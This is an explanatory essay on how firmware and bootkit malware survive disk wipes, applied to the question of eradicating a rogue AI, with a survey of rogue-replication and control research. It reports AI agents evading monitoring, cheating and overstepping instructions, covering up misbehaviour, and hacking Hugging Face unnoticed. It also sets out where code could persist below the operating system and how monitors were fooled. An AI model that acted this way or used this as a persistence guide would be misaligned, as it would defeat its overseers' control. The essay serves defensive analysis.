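# What firmware-level malware persistence teaches about removing a rogue AI

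## How a server starts, and where code can outlast a reinstall

Firmware is software stored on a chip inside a device. It starts or runs the device beneath the operating system. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as written into memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off. Most malware is stored above this level, in files on a disk, which a technician removes by wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system. A small class of malware survives this because its code is in firmware. Persistence is the security term for the ability of unwanted code to keep running, or to return, after a restart, a reinstall or a clean-up.

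The history of firmware-level malware is relevant to removing a rogue AI, which is an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. Whether switching off the machine or deleting the program would be enough depends partly on what a computer keeps when it is off and which parts store it.

In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft finalized in 2018, Regenscheid (2017) divides a computer into software and platform. The software is the operating system, the program that loads it, and everything that runs on top. The platform is the hardware and firmware needed to start the computer to the point where software can load. He notes that an owner can replace all of the software and leave the platform intact. He was explaining which parts a manufacturer is responsible for, but the same fact explains why a reinstall leaves firmware unchanged.

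### From standby power to the boot program

The DGX B300 is an NVIDIA server for training and running AI models, built around eight GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic). Plugging it in starts the baseboard management controller, or BMC, before anyone presses the power button. The BMC is a small, separate computer on the server's board that administrators use to manage the server remotely. According to NVIDIA's user guide (2025), a green light flashing once a second means that the BMC has booted and the rest of the machine is on standby. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the server cannot boot, but the BMC stays available.

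So a server that has been switched off may still have a computer running inside it. NVIDIA's *Safety* page for the closely related B200 warns that the power button does not cut all power, and that standby power flows as long as a live cord is connected. Cutting all power to the version of the B300 with its own power supplies means unplugging twelve cords.

The BMC has its own firmware and its own network port. An administrator can use the BMC to turn the server on and off, force a reset, use the screen and keyboard remotely, and update firmware. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), stresses that all this works separately from the operating system, even when the system is shut down. On an older Intel server board, the S2600WF, the BMC has 64 MB of flash memory for its firmware, 512 MB of working memory, and a further storage chip of 8 GB, according to Intel's specification. Many desktops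 and laptops have a rough counterpart called the management engine, a separate processor inside the main chipset or processor package, with its own firmware and wide access to the machine.

Pressing the power button, or sending the same command through the BMC, starts the main processors. Apart from some code built into the silicon, the first software they run is the boot firmware (Regenscheid, 2014, *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*). People still call it the BIOS, after an older design, but the current standard is UEFI. It is stored on the flash chip, a small memory chip on the motherboard. Intel's board has 64 MB for it, and the boot firmware package for one of NVIDIA's AI rack switches is 17 MB.

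The US National Security Agency sets out what happens next in six phases, in the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025):

1. The firmware initialises the basic hardware.
2. It sets up Secure Boot, a check that lets only signed boot programs run.
3. It wakes the storage, graphics and network devices.
4. It picks a disk partition to boot from.
5. The bootloader, a program on that partition, runs.
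6. The bootloader starts the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Firmware directs the first four phases, and software from the disk directs the last two. Under Secure Boot, the firmware checks each boot program against a deny list and an allow list before running it. It blocks any program that is on the deny list or missing from the allow list. After the firmware approves the bootloader, the bootloader takes over the checking and usually checks the kernel.

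These checks have gaps. To start faster, some machines skip the check on components that have not changed. Secure Boot also cannot prove its state to an outsider on its own. That requires attestation, in which a machine provides signed evidence of which firmware and software it has loaded, commonly using a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Secure Boot begins only in phase two, so it relies on earlier code that it has not checked. Every such scheme has a root of trust, the component that must be sound for any later check on the machine to be reliable.

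### From the disk to a running model

The B300 loads its operating system, a version of Linux, from a pair of 1.92 TB drives that hold identical copies. The operating system then starts the GPU driver and whatever program serves the model.

That program needs the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The weights may be stored on the server's own drives (the B300 has eight more, totaling about 31 TB) or arrive over the network from shared storage. The model can run only after the serving program loads them into GPU memory. The eight GPUs have 2.3 TB of memory in total, and the server has 2 TB of main memory as standard.

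A server starts mostly by running a series of loaders, which are small programs that each fetch or start a larger one. The boot firmware fetches a bootloader, the bootloader fetches a kernel, and eventually a program fetches the model's weights. The later stages have far more space available. The B300 server's GPU memory is about 36,000 times the size of a 64 MB flash chip, so code that fetches a model may fit on the chip even though a model built to fill the server could not.

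### What each action erases

The table shows how each action a technician might take affects the places where code or data can stay. The disk and memory sizes are from the B300 and the flash sizes are from Intel's older board, so they are a guide to scale and do not describe one real machine. "Flash rewritten" means that only the boot firmware's chip is rewritten.

| Layer and contents | Rough room | Restart | Disks wiped | Disks replaced | Flash rewritten | Motherboard replaced |
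|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main and GPU memory: the running model | 2 TB and 2.3 TB | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone, at the restart | Gone |
| Disks: bootloader, operating system, stored weights | About 35 TB | Stays | Gone | Gone | Stays | Stays, if the disks move across |
| The disks' own firmware | Varies | Stays | Stays | Gone | Stays | Stays, if the disks move across |
| Boot firmware on the flash chip | 64 MB | Stays | Stays | Stays | Gone | Gone |
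| BMC firmware and storage | 64 MB and 8 GB | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Gone only if the BMC goes too |
| Firmware in GPUs, network cards and power supplies | Varies | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays, if the parts move across |
| Copies and accounts on other machines | No fixed limit | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Nearly every "Gone" needs a qualification. A disk wipe has to be done properly. NVIDIA's guide gives a secure erase procedure for the B300 because deleting files or reformatting is less thorough. If a technician replaces only one of the paired boot drives, the system can rebuild the new drive from the old copy.

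Rewriting a server's firmware involves many components. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, from August 2026, lists 21 separately versioned firmware entries for this server model, including those for the drives, power supplies, network cards and TPM. Updating the motherboard side one component at a time takes about an hour and fifty minutes. New firmware does not always take effect immediately. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* calls for resetting the BMC after some updates, fully power cycling the server after others, and unplugging every power supply for a few components. Some servers also keep a backup image of the boot firmware for emergencies, and Regenscheid's server guidelines warn that an intruder may tamper with the backup even where the main copy is well protected.

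Replacing the motherboard may leave some firmware in place, because the components on it vary between servers. On the B300, for example, the BMC is on its own replaceable module, and the main network cards are in the tray with the GPUs. A technician who installs a new motherboard but reuses the expensive parts also keeps their firmware.

The table shows where code could stay, not how easily it could get there. The B300 refuses firmware images that lack a valid signature, so an intruder would have to defeat or bypass that check. *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards* (Sampath, 2024) proposes that devices in very large data centres start without any firmware in flash, partly because of the risk of bootkits (malware that runs before the operating system by altering the boot process). A device that received fresh firmware at every start would lose any malware in its firmware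 when it restarted, but its owner would have to trust the machine that sent the new copy.

### Why lower layers can alter or hide from higher ones

Part of the problem is the order in which a server's software starts. Code that runs first sets the conditions for code that runs later, and an operating system cannot inspect start-up steps that finished before it was running. It can read the firmware's report of those steps, but then it is relying on the firmware to be accurate. The NSA's Secure Boot guidance describes a bootkit that exploited this. Affected machines kept reporting Secure Boot as active and enforcing after it could no longer use its lists.

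Lower layers also keep their access after the machine has started. Some boot firmware stays in memory and can run alongside the operating system. According to Regenscheid, a server's BMC can often update firmware and software, change settings and read the main memory. The NSA (2023) warned that an intruder who controls a BMC could disable both Secure Boot and the TPM, and could alter data on any attached drive. If a technician reinstalls the operating system while the intruder still controls the BMC, the intruder could alter the new copy.

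Malicious firmware can also hide from security tools. An antivirus program runs on the operating system and reads files through it. The operating system gets those files from the drive, whose own firmware supplies the data. If that firmware returns false data, everything above it may still look normal. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019), part of a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists malicious component firmware as a way to survive the re-imaging of a hard disk and to evade defences that run on the host. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* raises the same concern about AI clusters, where thousands of servers may share one management network and a single compromised BMC could offer a route to others.

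Code beneath the operating system can deceive the software above it on the same machine, but it doesn't have that power over a separate device on the network. Anything it fetches or sends over the network has to pass through equipment it may not control. This is one reason InfoQ advises putting BMCs on a dedicated network and monitoring the traffic.

### What persistence can mean for an AI

Persistence is a fairly simple idea for ordinary malware, because the code that survives often does the harm itself or can readily download the code that does. It can mean three different things for a large AI model, and these are easily confused in arguments about whether an AI could "survive" a clean-up.

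**The weights survive.** A copy of the model remains on a disk, in a backup or in another data centre. The copy is a very large file that does nothing until a person or a program runs it on suitable hardware. Wiping a server removes only the copies on that server.

**A loader survives.** A small program remains, perhaps in firmware, and at the next start it tries to fetch the weights or run them. Size is much less of an obstacle here, but the loader still needs a copy of the weights that it can reach and hardware that can run them.

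**A credential or account survives.** A password, access key or rented cloud account still works and can be used to run the system again, even if nothing remains on the original machine. The B300 offers a modest example. Its BMC keeps a list of users separate from the operating system's, so a reinstall leaves those logins unchanged. The BMC's maintenance menu also has an option to preserve its configuration. Erasing disks does not revoke a surviving credential, so it must be revoked separately.

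Incident responders, the people who deal with break-ins, also distinguish containment, which stops an intruder from acting or spreading, from eradication, which removes it so that it cannot return. The phrase "pulling the plug" blurs the two. Unplugging all twelve cords of a B300 completely contains whatever was running on it for as long as the cords stay out. But it eradicates very little, because it clears the memory and leaves everything on the disks and in the firmware intact. It also does nothing about a second copy running somewhere else, so containment depends on knowing where the copies are. Eradication also requires the responder to be right about every row of the table, including the last, which has no fixed list of machines to check.

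## Three views of what removing a rogue AI would take

Suppose an AI company finds an agent (a model that can take actions such as running code) operating on one of its servers without permission, and a technician stops it by unplugging the server. The company now has to decide what to do before plugging the server back in, and published work points to three answers. It could wipe the disks, reinstall the software and carry on. It could refuse to trust the server until someone has restored all of its firmware or replaced the machine. Or it could leave the server for later and start looking for copies of the agent elsewhere.

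Few researchers have addressed that decision directly. Those who study rogue AI have mostly asked whether anyone could shut one down, and those who study firmware have mostly considered human intruders, so the case for each answer has to be pieced together from their work.

### Wipe the disks and rebuild

The case for a simple rebuild starts from the fact that a large model needs machines with a lot of fast memory. An AI company knows where its own machines are and can turn them off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward, technically, as long as the AI stays inside datacentres. In the paper's optimistic scenario, a rogue system has reached only a few datacentres, which the authorities can easily find and switch off.

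The best evidence that current systems would lose against a determined response comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

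METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR did not find that a small deployment would fail while nobody was looking for it.

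80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from a non-profit that covers AI risk, explains what "small" means and why growing would be difficult. An agent might get enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. To spread and last for weeks, it would have to work out what was monitoring it, keep its credentials valid, start backup copies and communicate with them discreetly. Meanwhile, the company's cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring would record its activity. If someone investigated, one inconsistency between those records could expose the whole operation.

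David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a malicious version of Claude, the company's model. He collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. Rein disabled or fooled the monitoring with modest effort, but METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. Rein estimated that a misaligned Claude would give itself away within days, or weeks at most, because achieving anything significant takes many actions.

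Two further findings support the case for a rebuild. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to the weights, which makes it harder for an agent to take a copy out of the company. METR also found that agents routinely cheated or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a job may have made no preparations to survive a clean-up.

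The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed, reached a compatible conclusion, judging that the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence was still large. The report uses "persistence" more broadly than security engineers do, to mean continuing to operate despite attempts at shutdown, which could include copying to new hardware or resisting people who try to regain control. It found that researchers had demonstrated this only in certain laboratory settings. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers, but models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

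Some of their evidence was already ageing. The replication results they reproduce come from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which dates from early 2025, and GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success on its simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

METR's assessment covered only 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies took part voluntarily, could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and could redact what they had shared. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and more than six months have now passed.

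Events since then have exposed a weakness in the argument. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), published in November, dates the first series of real-world "bounded" loss-of-control incidents to 2026. "Bounded" is the middle of its three degrees of severity. All of the incidents began with AI that companies were using internally, and together they involved every leading AI company. In one incident, examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over several days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know they were doing it.

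METR's reassurance was about agents facing an active investigation, but a company cannot investigate something it hasn't noticed. Rogue agents may also be getting harder to notice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. In October, METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. It also argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

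This evidence doesn't show that a reinstall is enough, and neither METR nor Bengio and colleagues claim that it is. METR assessed whether a company could find a rogue deployment and stop it, which is containment. 80,000 Hours' account discusses eradication only briefly. It says that an agent might plant vulnerabilities that would make later sabotage easier before the company caught it, and that the company would then find and reverse most of them. A company that rebuilds and carries on accepts the risk from any it missed.

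### Restore the firmware or replace the machine

Firmware security specialists would ask whether the company could have missed something below the operating system. As the NSA's warning about BMCs implies, a reinstall may leave an intruder in control of the layers beneath the new operating system, so a clean result from a scanner running on it gives an investigator little reason to believe the intruder is gone.

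On this view, the company should distrust the hardware until it has either replaced the machine or restored the firmware from a sound copy, using a method that does not rely on the suspect firmware. This holds even if firmware attacks are rare, as long as the intruder could have reached the firmware and the company has no good way to rule out that it did. The case for replacement is stronger when a mistake would do more harm, and here a mistake could let a rogue AI return to a cluster of powerful computers.

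Neither the NSA nor Regenscheid, whose NIST guidelines cover restoring firmware as well as protecting it, was writing about AI. Their reasoning applies to a rogue AI only if the AI could have put working code into firmware, and METR's findings on that are mixed. METR found agents strongest at tasks where progress is easy to check, such as finding vulnerabilities. Agents were much worse at stealth and at anticipating an adversary, and malicious firmware is of little use once a defender has found it. A company might reasonably suspect its firmware after an incident involving a highly capable agent with broad access, but it would have less reason to if an agent had taken some spare computing power for an afternoon.

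The obvious objection to the rule "distrust anything the intruder could have reached" is cost. Replacing a laptop is cheap compared with a serious breach. An AI server is far more expensive, has firmware in many separate components, and may share a management network with thousands of others. Applied strictly, the rule could require replacing a whole cluster because of one server. Supporters of the rule therefore need a way to determine which machines an intruder actually reached, using evidence from outside those machines.

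Several of the specialists who make this argument have a commercial interest in it. The companies Eclypsium and Binarly publish research on firmware vulnerabilities and sell products that inspect firmware. Other researchers and the manufacturers can check the vulnerabilities these companies report. The commercial interest matters more for claims about how often attackers use firmware, or how much a typical company should spend on the problem, because outsiders can rarely verify them. The NSA and NIST share the basic concern and don't sell such products.

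### Look for the other copies

A company could restore every chip in a server and still have a rogue AI if another copy were running elsewhere. Those who worry most about this consider firmware largely irrelevant, because an AI with many copies on ordinary computers can survive the removal of any one of them.

METR calls the scenario "rogue replication" and published an analysis of it in November 2024. In a later evaluation, METR described it as AI systems being able to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently from humans, and to evade attempts to shut those resources down. The scenario has four steps:

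1. The weights leave their developer's control, because the developer publishes them, someone steals them or the AI itself copies them out.
2. The AI obtains money, and with it computers to run on.
3. It installs copies of itself on those computers and keeps them running.
4. It stays ahead of the companies and authorities that are trying to find the copies and shut them down.

The first step depends a good deal on how widely the weights have spread. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that authorities might be able to stop the spread if only a limited group has a copy, but that this chance is largely gone once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. The paper also disputes the claim that large models need conspicuous hardware. It describes frontier models as relatively small and says a catastrophically dangerous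 one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster.

The second step is economic. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, supposes that a GPU costs $1 an hour to rent. An AI that can continuously earn that much without human help can pay for its own hardware. If it earns more, it can spend the surplus on another copy, which also earns a surplus, and the population grows exponentially as long as more work and hardware are available. Segerie expects the number of copies to level off eventually, but thinks the AI could by then be like an endemic virus.

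People who have considered the later steps are often pessimistic about removal. Segerie argues that restarting every machine at every cloud provider would not be enough, because people could download the model and run it again, or the AI could lie dormant on local computers. A single surviving copy would be enough for it to spread again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that once a replicating population is loose across many organisations' systems, no one has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all of them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports an experiment in self-replication, concludes that there would be "no single off switch". *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report by Vermeer that considers measures as drastic as shutting down the global internet.

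*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls datacentre shutdown fairly straightforward, but rates an AI spread widely across personal computers as much harder to shut down and warns that tracking down rogue AIs could be effectively impossible. One of its suggestions is to intervene earlier, with stronger identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms. These would make it harder for an AI to earn money and rent computers.

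A reply to Segerie's post argues that the scenario is overrated. By the commenter's account, replicating AIs would have to operate at the fringes of society and constantly evade detection. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would attract law enforcement. The commenter accepts that superintelligent systems could manage all this, but thinks that at roughly human ability, the millions of models that people deploy deliberately, some of them on very sensitive work, pose greater dangers.

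Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous the copies would be, not whether anyone could remove them all. A population of rogue AIs might be too short of resources and too often disrupted to threaten anybody, yet still be impossible to eradicate, much as old computer worms can keep circulating for years. Segerie concedes that early versions would probably be "very dumb" and that society could perhaps stop them if they caused enough disruption. His estimate of a 60% chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control applies only to an AI that can hide successfully and resist shutdown. His case for permanence counts dormant copies of the weights on people's hard drives as well as running copies.

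METR's forecasts have been more cautious than Segerie's. In November 2025, while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged rogue replication very unlikely for agents that OpenAI might develop over the following six months if trends held. METR based this on "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent completes half the time. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR considered anything below 20 hours too low for rogue replication, and its deliberately aggressive projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. It also noted that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks, and that a rogue AI would have to cope with police and fraud investigators. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve the text of METR's evaluation.

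That forecast extended only to the spring of 2026, and its reasoning is now less reassuring. By then, according to 80,000 Hours, the most capable models METR examined could complete almost all of its software engineering tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. When progress was easy to check, METR found agents finishing projects that would take human experts weeks. Most of the remaining reassurance comes from agents' poor judgement and poor stealth, which were also METR's main reason for thinking that a company could shut down a rogue deployment on its own computers. If agents improve at those skills, a company would be less certain of shutting down a rogue deployment, and replication beyond its computers would become more plausible.

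METR still considered the question open in November 2025, when it listed rogue replication as one of its two key threat models, along with AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Six months later, the *Frontier Risk Report* focused on agents inside AI companies, where the 2026 incidents began.

### What would settle the disagreement

No one has publicly reported an AI system persisting in firmware. Bengio and colleagues describe self-copying from one server to another, which did not require firmware. Any claim that an AI could survive in firmware is therefore an inference from what ordinary malware has done and what models can do in tests.

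The three answers partly address different situations, and a company could need all of them after a single incident. It might rebuild most of its servers, replace a few and search for copies of the AI outside the company. But supporters of the three answers would disagree about how much effort to put into each, and that depends on four questions of fact.

One question is how often, if ever, low-level code survives a clean-up. If malware in firmware has seldom outlasted a competent response, wiping and rebuilding is a sensible default and replacing hardware is a precaution for rare cases. A record of repeated reinfection would support the firmware specialists' view.

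Another question is whether a model could fit on the chip. If only a loader would fit, finding the copy of the weights it fetches, or blocking its access to that copy, might help more than replacing the chip.

The firmware specialists' case depends on nobody being able to show that a machine is clean, or at least not by relying on the machine's own reports. If reliable attestation or an outside inspection could establish that the firmware was sound, a company could keep its expensive hardware, and the practical difference between rebuilding and replacing would shrink considerably.

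The last is whether people can cut the power in practice. For one server, this means unplugging it. For a large cluster, someone needs the authority to halt a lot of other work and must be willing to use it quickly on incomplete evidence. For copies scattered across many countries and owners, someone would first have to find the machines.

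## Bootkits and boot firmware implants: what survived, and what removed it

Whether a company can safely reuse a server after wiping it depends partly on how often code beneath the operating system has survived a wipe. Six well-documented pieces of malware offer a reasonable test. LoJax, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand are firmware implants, meaning malware stored in a firmware chip. BlackLotus, Bootkitty and HybridPetya are bootkits that start from the disk.

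Not all of them were used in attacks. Researchers know Bootkitty and HybridPetya only from files uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. ESET, the Slovak security company that analysed both, found no victims of either.

### Implants in the flash chip

ESET's *LoJax* (2018) was the first published account of a firmware implant on a victim's computer. Sednit, the hacking group better known as Fancy Bear, had copied the design of LoJack, anti-theft software that many laptop makers build into their firmware so that a thief cannot remove it by replacing the disk. Sednit changed a few tens of bytes in an old copy of LoJack's small Windows program so that it contacted Sednit's servers. The group also wrote its own module to the flash chip of at least one machine. Each time that machine started, the module restored the altered program to the disk and set Windows to run it.

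The Windows program could download further malware, though ESET never saw it do so. On a couple of machines it was the only Sednit tool present, and ESET thought it was a backup in case the group lost its main access. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and Central and Eastern Europe. ESET confirmed the flash chip module in only one case and thought Sednit had saved it for important organisations with vulnerable machines.

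To remove LoJax, the owner had to rewrite the flash chip or replace the motherboard. Reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk would not have removed it. An ordinary firmware update might have worked, but only if it rewrote the chip's entire boot firmware region.

LoJax was also fairly easy to prevent. The version ESET analysed would have failed on a modern machine whose manufacturer had set up the chip's write protection properly. Secure Boot would not have helped, because its root of trust is the contents of the flash chip. A check anchored in the hardware, such as Intel's Boot Guard, would have prevented the altered machine from starting.

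Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported MoonBounce in January 2022, after its firmware scanner flagged a single machine. The victim was an organisation that controlled several transport technology businesses, and Kaspersky linked the implant to APT41, a Chinese-speaking hacking group. MoonBounce altered an existing part of the boot firmware. During start-up it placed malware in Windows' memory, leaving no file on the disk. The malware then tried to download another program, which Kaspersky never obtained.

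CosmicStrand, which Kaspersky described in July 2022, worked in a broadly similar way. It changed Windows as Windows loaded, then fetched code from the attackers' server. It infected the firmware of Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards of an older design. Its victims appeared to be private individuals in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia. Kaspersky could not explain why the attackers targeted them or how the implant reached their machines.

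ESET's remedy for LoJax applies to both, because they were in the same place as LoJax. Wiping or replacing the disk would not have removed either one.

### Bootkits on the disk

In its LoJax paper, ESET wrote that bootkits, meaning those of an older design, were "no longer possible with the new UEFI implementation". Less than five years later, ESET researchers documented BlackLotus, the first publicly known bootkit in real use that could bypass Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 machine.

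Starting in October 2022, a seller advertised the BlackLotus bootkit on hacking forums for $5,000. It was stored on the EFI system partition, the small area of a disk that holds boot programs. Once running, it turned off Windows' disk encryption and built-in antivirus, then installed a driver and a program that could download more malware. ESET published its analysis in March 2023. It concluded from the few samples it had obtained that not many criminals had started using BlackLotus, but it gave no number of victims.

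To remove BlackLotus, Microsoft advised reformatting both the boot partition and the Windows partition, or restoring both from a clean backup. ESET also recommended deleting the attacker's signing key, which BlackLotus had registered as trusted in the machine's firmware settings. Wiping the disk does not remove this key, and someone had to be physically present to delete it. The key does not run any code itself, but while it remains, the machine may accept another boot program from the same attacker.

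Bootkitty was the first UEFI bootkit for Linux, which matters here because AI servers generally run Linux. Students on a South Korean security training programme made it, and ESET reported it in November 2024. It supported only a few versions of Ubuntu and could not run with Secure Boot on unless the attacker had already installed a certificate. It switched off some of the kernel's signature checks and tried to load two further programs, which ESET did not have. Restoring the original bootloader was enough to remove it.

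HybridPetya, which ESET described in September 2025, resembles the destructive Petya and NotPetya malware of 2016 and 2017. Before Windows starts, it encrypts the disk's index of file locations, then demands $1,000 in bitcoin. One version could get past Secure Boot on machines that lacked a January 2025 security update. If the victim enters the right key, HybridPetya decrypts the index and restores the original boot programs. Wiping the disk also removes it, but the owner loses any files that were not backed up.

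### Two patterns, checked against the six

| Malware | Where it lived | What it did after start-up | Known victims | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoJax | Flash chip | Put a small Windows program back on the disk | At least one confirmed | Rewriting the chip or replacing the motherboard |
| MoonBounce | Flash chip | Started a downloader in Windows' memory | One machine | Rewriting the chip or replacing the motherboard |
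| CosmicStrand | Flash chip | Altered Windows, then fetched code | Individuals in four countries, no total | Rewriting the chip or replacing the motherboard |
| BlackLotus | Boot partition | Turned off defences and started a downloader | In use, no total | Wiping the whole disk and deleting the attacker's key |
| Bootkitty | Boot partition | Weakened Linux's checks and tried to load two programs | None | Restoring the original bootloader |
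| HybridPetya | Boot partition | Encrypted the disk's file index | None | Entering the key, or wiping the disk |

In five of the six cases, the code that ran early served mainly to start something else, so it could be very small. LoJax's module fitted into free space on the chip beside the manufacturer's firmware. The driver that carried CosmicStrand was about 97 KB, including the manufacturer's code, and BlackLotus's seller advertised it as 80 KB. A 64 MB flash chip like the one on Intel's server board could hold more than 600 copies of the CosmicStrand driver.

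HybridPetya is the exception because its early-boot code does the damage itself. Encrypting a disk's index takes little code and no outside help.

Because they were small, LoJax, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand all depended on a remote server to supply the next stage. If that server goes offline or a network filter blocks the connection, the implant still runs each time the computer starts, but it can't fetch anything. A rogue AI that left a loader in firmware would have the same problem.

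The other pattern is that all three implants in the chip could survive a disk replacement, which would remove all three bootkits. Even then, BlackLotus would leave its key behind. Reinstalling Windows or Linux does not always erase the boot partition, so it may leave a bootkit in place. This is why Microsoft's advice for BlackLotus mentioned both the operating system partition and the boot partition.

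A thorough disk wipe would have removed, or nearly removed, three of these six and failed against the other three. That ratio is a poor guide to the odds in a typical break-in, because most malware never goes below the operating system. The three implants have very few confirmed victims between them. LoJax needed an old or badly configured machine, and CosmicStrand was found only on older motherboards.

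The true number is probably higher. ESET and Kaspersky found these implants with scanners that read the firmware, and a product that checks only files on the disk would have missed them. Kaspersky traced CosmicStrand back to the end of 2016, more than five years before its report, although the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had described an early version in 2017. All four pieces of malware that researchers found in use targeted Windows, so they are indirect evidence about Linux GPU servers.

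Wiping the disks properly is a sensible default for most intrusions. It is a less sensible default for an AI company facing a capable intruder that wants to stay, because Sednit seems to have used the firmware chip under those conditions.

### Why Secure Boot takes so long to repair

Secure Boot should stop most bootkits, but BlackLotus got past it by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than a year before ESET's report. Installing the new version is enough to fix an ordinary program, but the old version of a signed boot program still has a valid signature after the repair. An attacker can supply a copy of that old version, and the firmware will accept it.

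The only way to stop this is to revoke the old boot program by adding it to the deny list. Every machine keeps its own deny list in its firmware, so each one has to be updated separately. Revoking the program may also stop machines that still use it from starting, and the same goes for recovery disks and old backups. Microsoft began releasing its revocations for the BlackLotus flaws in May 2023 and left them off by default so administrators could test them first.

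Storage space also limits revocation. According to the developers of shim, a small program that lets Linux and other software start under a Microsoft signature, machines typically have 32 KB for revocations. One round of revocations in 2020 used about 10 KB of that.

Old copies of shim have since become a problem. In July 2026, ESET (2026) announced it had found 11 vulnerable copies, all with valid Microsoft signatures and some with flaws a decade old. They came from diagnostic tools, versions of Linux and other utilities. Machines without any of that software were also at risk, because an attacker could supply the shim. Most UEFI machines trusted the Microsoft certificate behind these signatures, although Microsoft expected that trust to be off by default on one class of high-security Windows 11 PCs.

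Microsoft has revoked all 11 shims. Windows machines should receive the revocations automatically, while Linux machines should get them through a separate firmware update service. ESET blamed the exposure on too little attention to revoking old shims, which can lack newer security mechanisms. In its announcement, ESET described what an attacker could do with the shims but reported no attacks that had used them.

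Revocation is harder still when computer makers sign programs with their own keys. CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), a June notice, covers 12 such programs, most of them command-line tools for diagnosing or configuring a machine. To exploit one, an attacker would need administrator rights or physical access, and a machine that trusts the relevant maker. Each maker has its own revocation list. The centre began notifying companies in March, but three months later it still listed the status of 20 of the 27 as unknown. AMD declined to issue a formal vulnerability identifier for its program, one of the 12, because the product no longer received security support.

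Microsoft is also replacing the certificates it issued in 2011, which most PCs have used for more than a decade to check whether boot programs are trusted. Two of these expired in June 2026 and another in October. Microsoft created the replacements in 2023 and has been distributing them through Windows updates, though some machines need new firmware from their manufacturer first. Microsoft says a machine that does not get the new certificates will still start but cannot receive new protections for the boot process, including later additions to the deny list.

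The new certificates do not cancel the old ones. The certificate behind ESET's 11 shims expired in late June, but ESET was still warning in mid-July about any machine that trusted it. Firmware generally keeps accepting an expired certificate until someone removes it from the allow list or adds it to the deny list. Either step would also block every harmless program that depends on that certificate, so an owner has to replace those programs first.

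A company with thousands of servers has therefore fixed Secure Boot only if thousands of separate lists are correct. It can use attestation to check them remotely.

### The EDK II network-boot flaw

A flaw in EDK II that became public in October 2026 is more directly relevant to AI servers. Most hardware makers use EDK II, which is open source, to build their boot firmware. An attacker who can reach a machine while it boots over a network may be able to run code on it before the operating system loads. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10. In a laboratory test, Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system on a machine with Secure Boot turned on.

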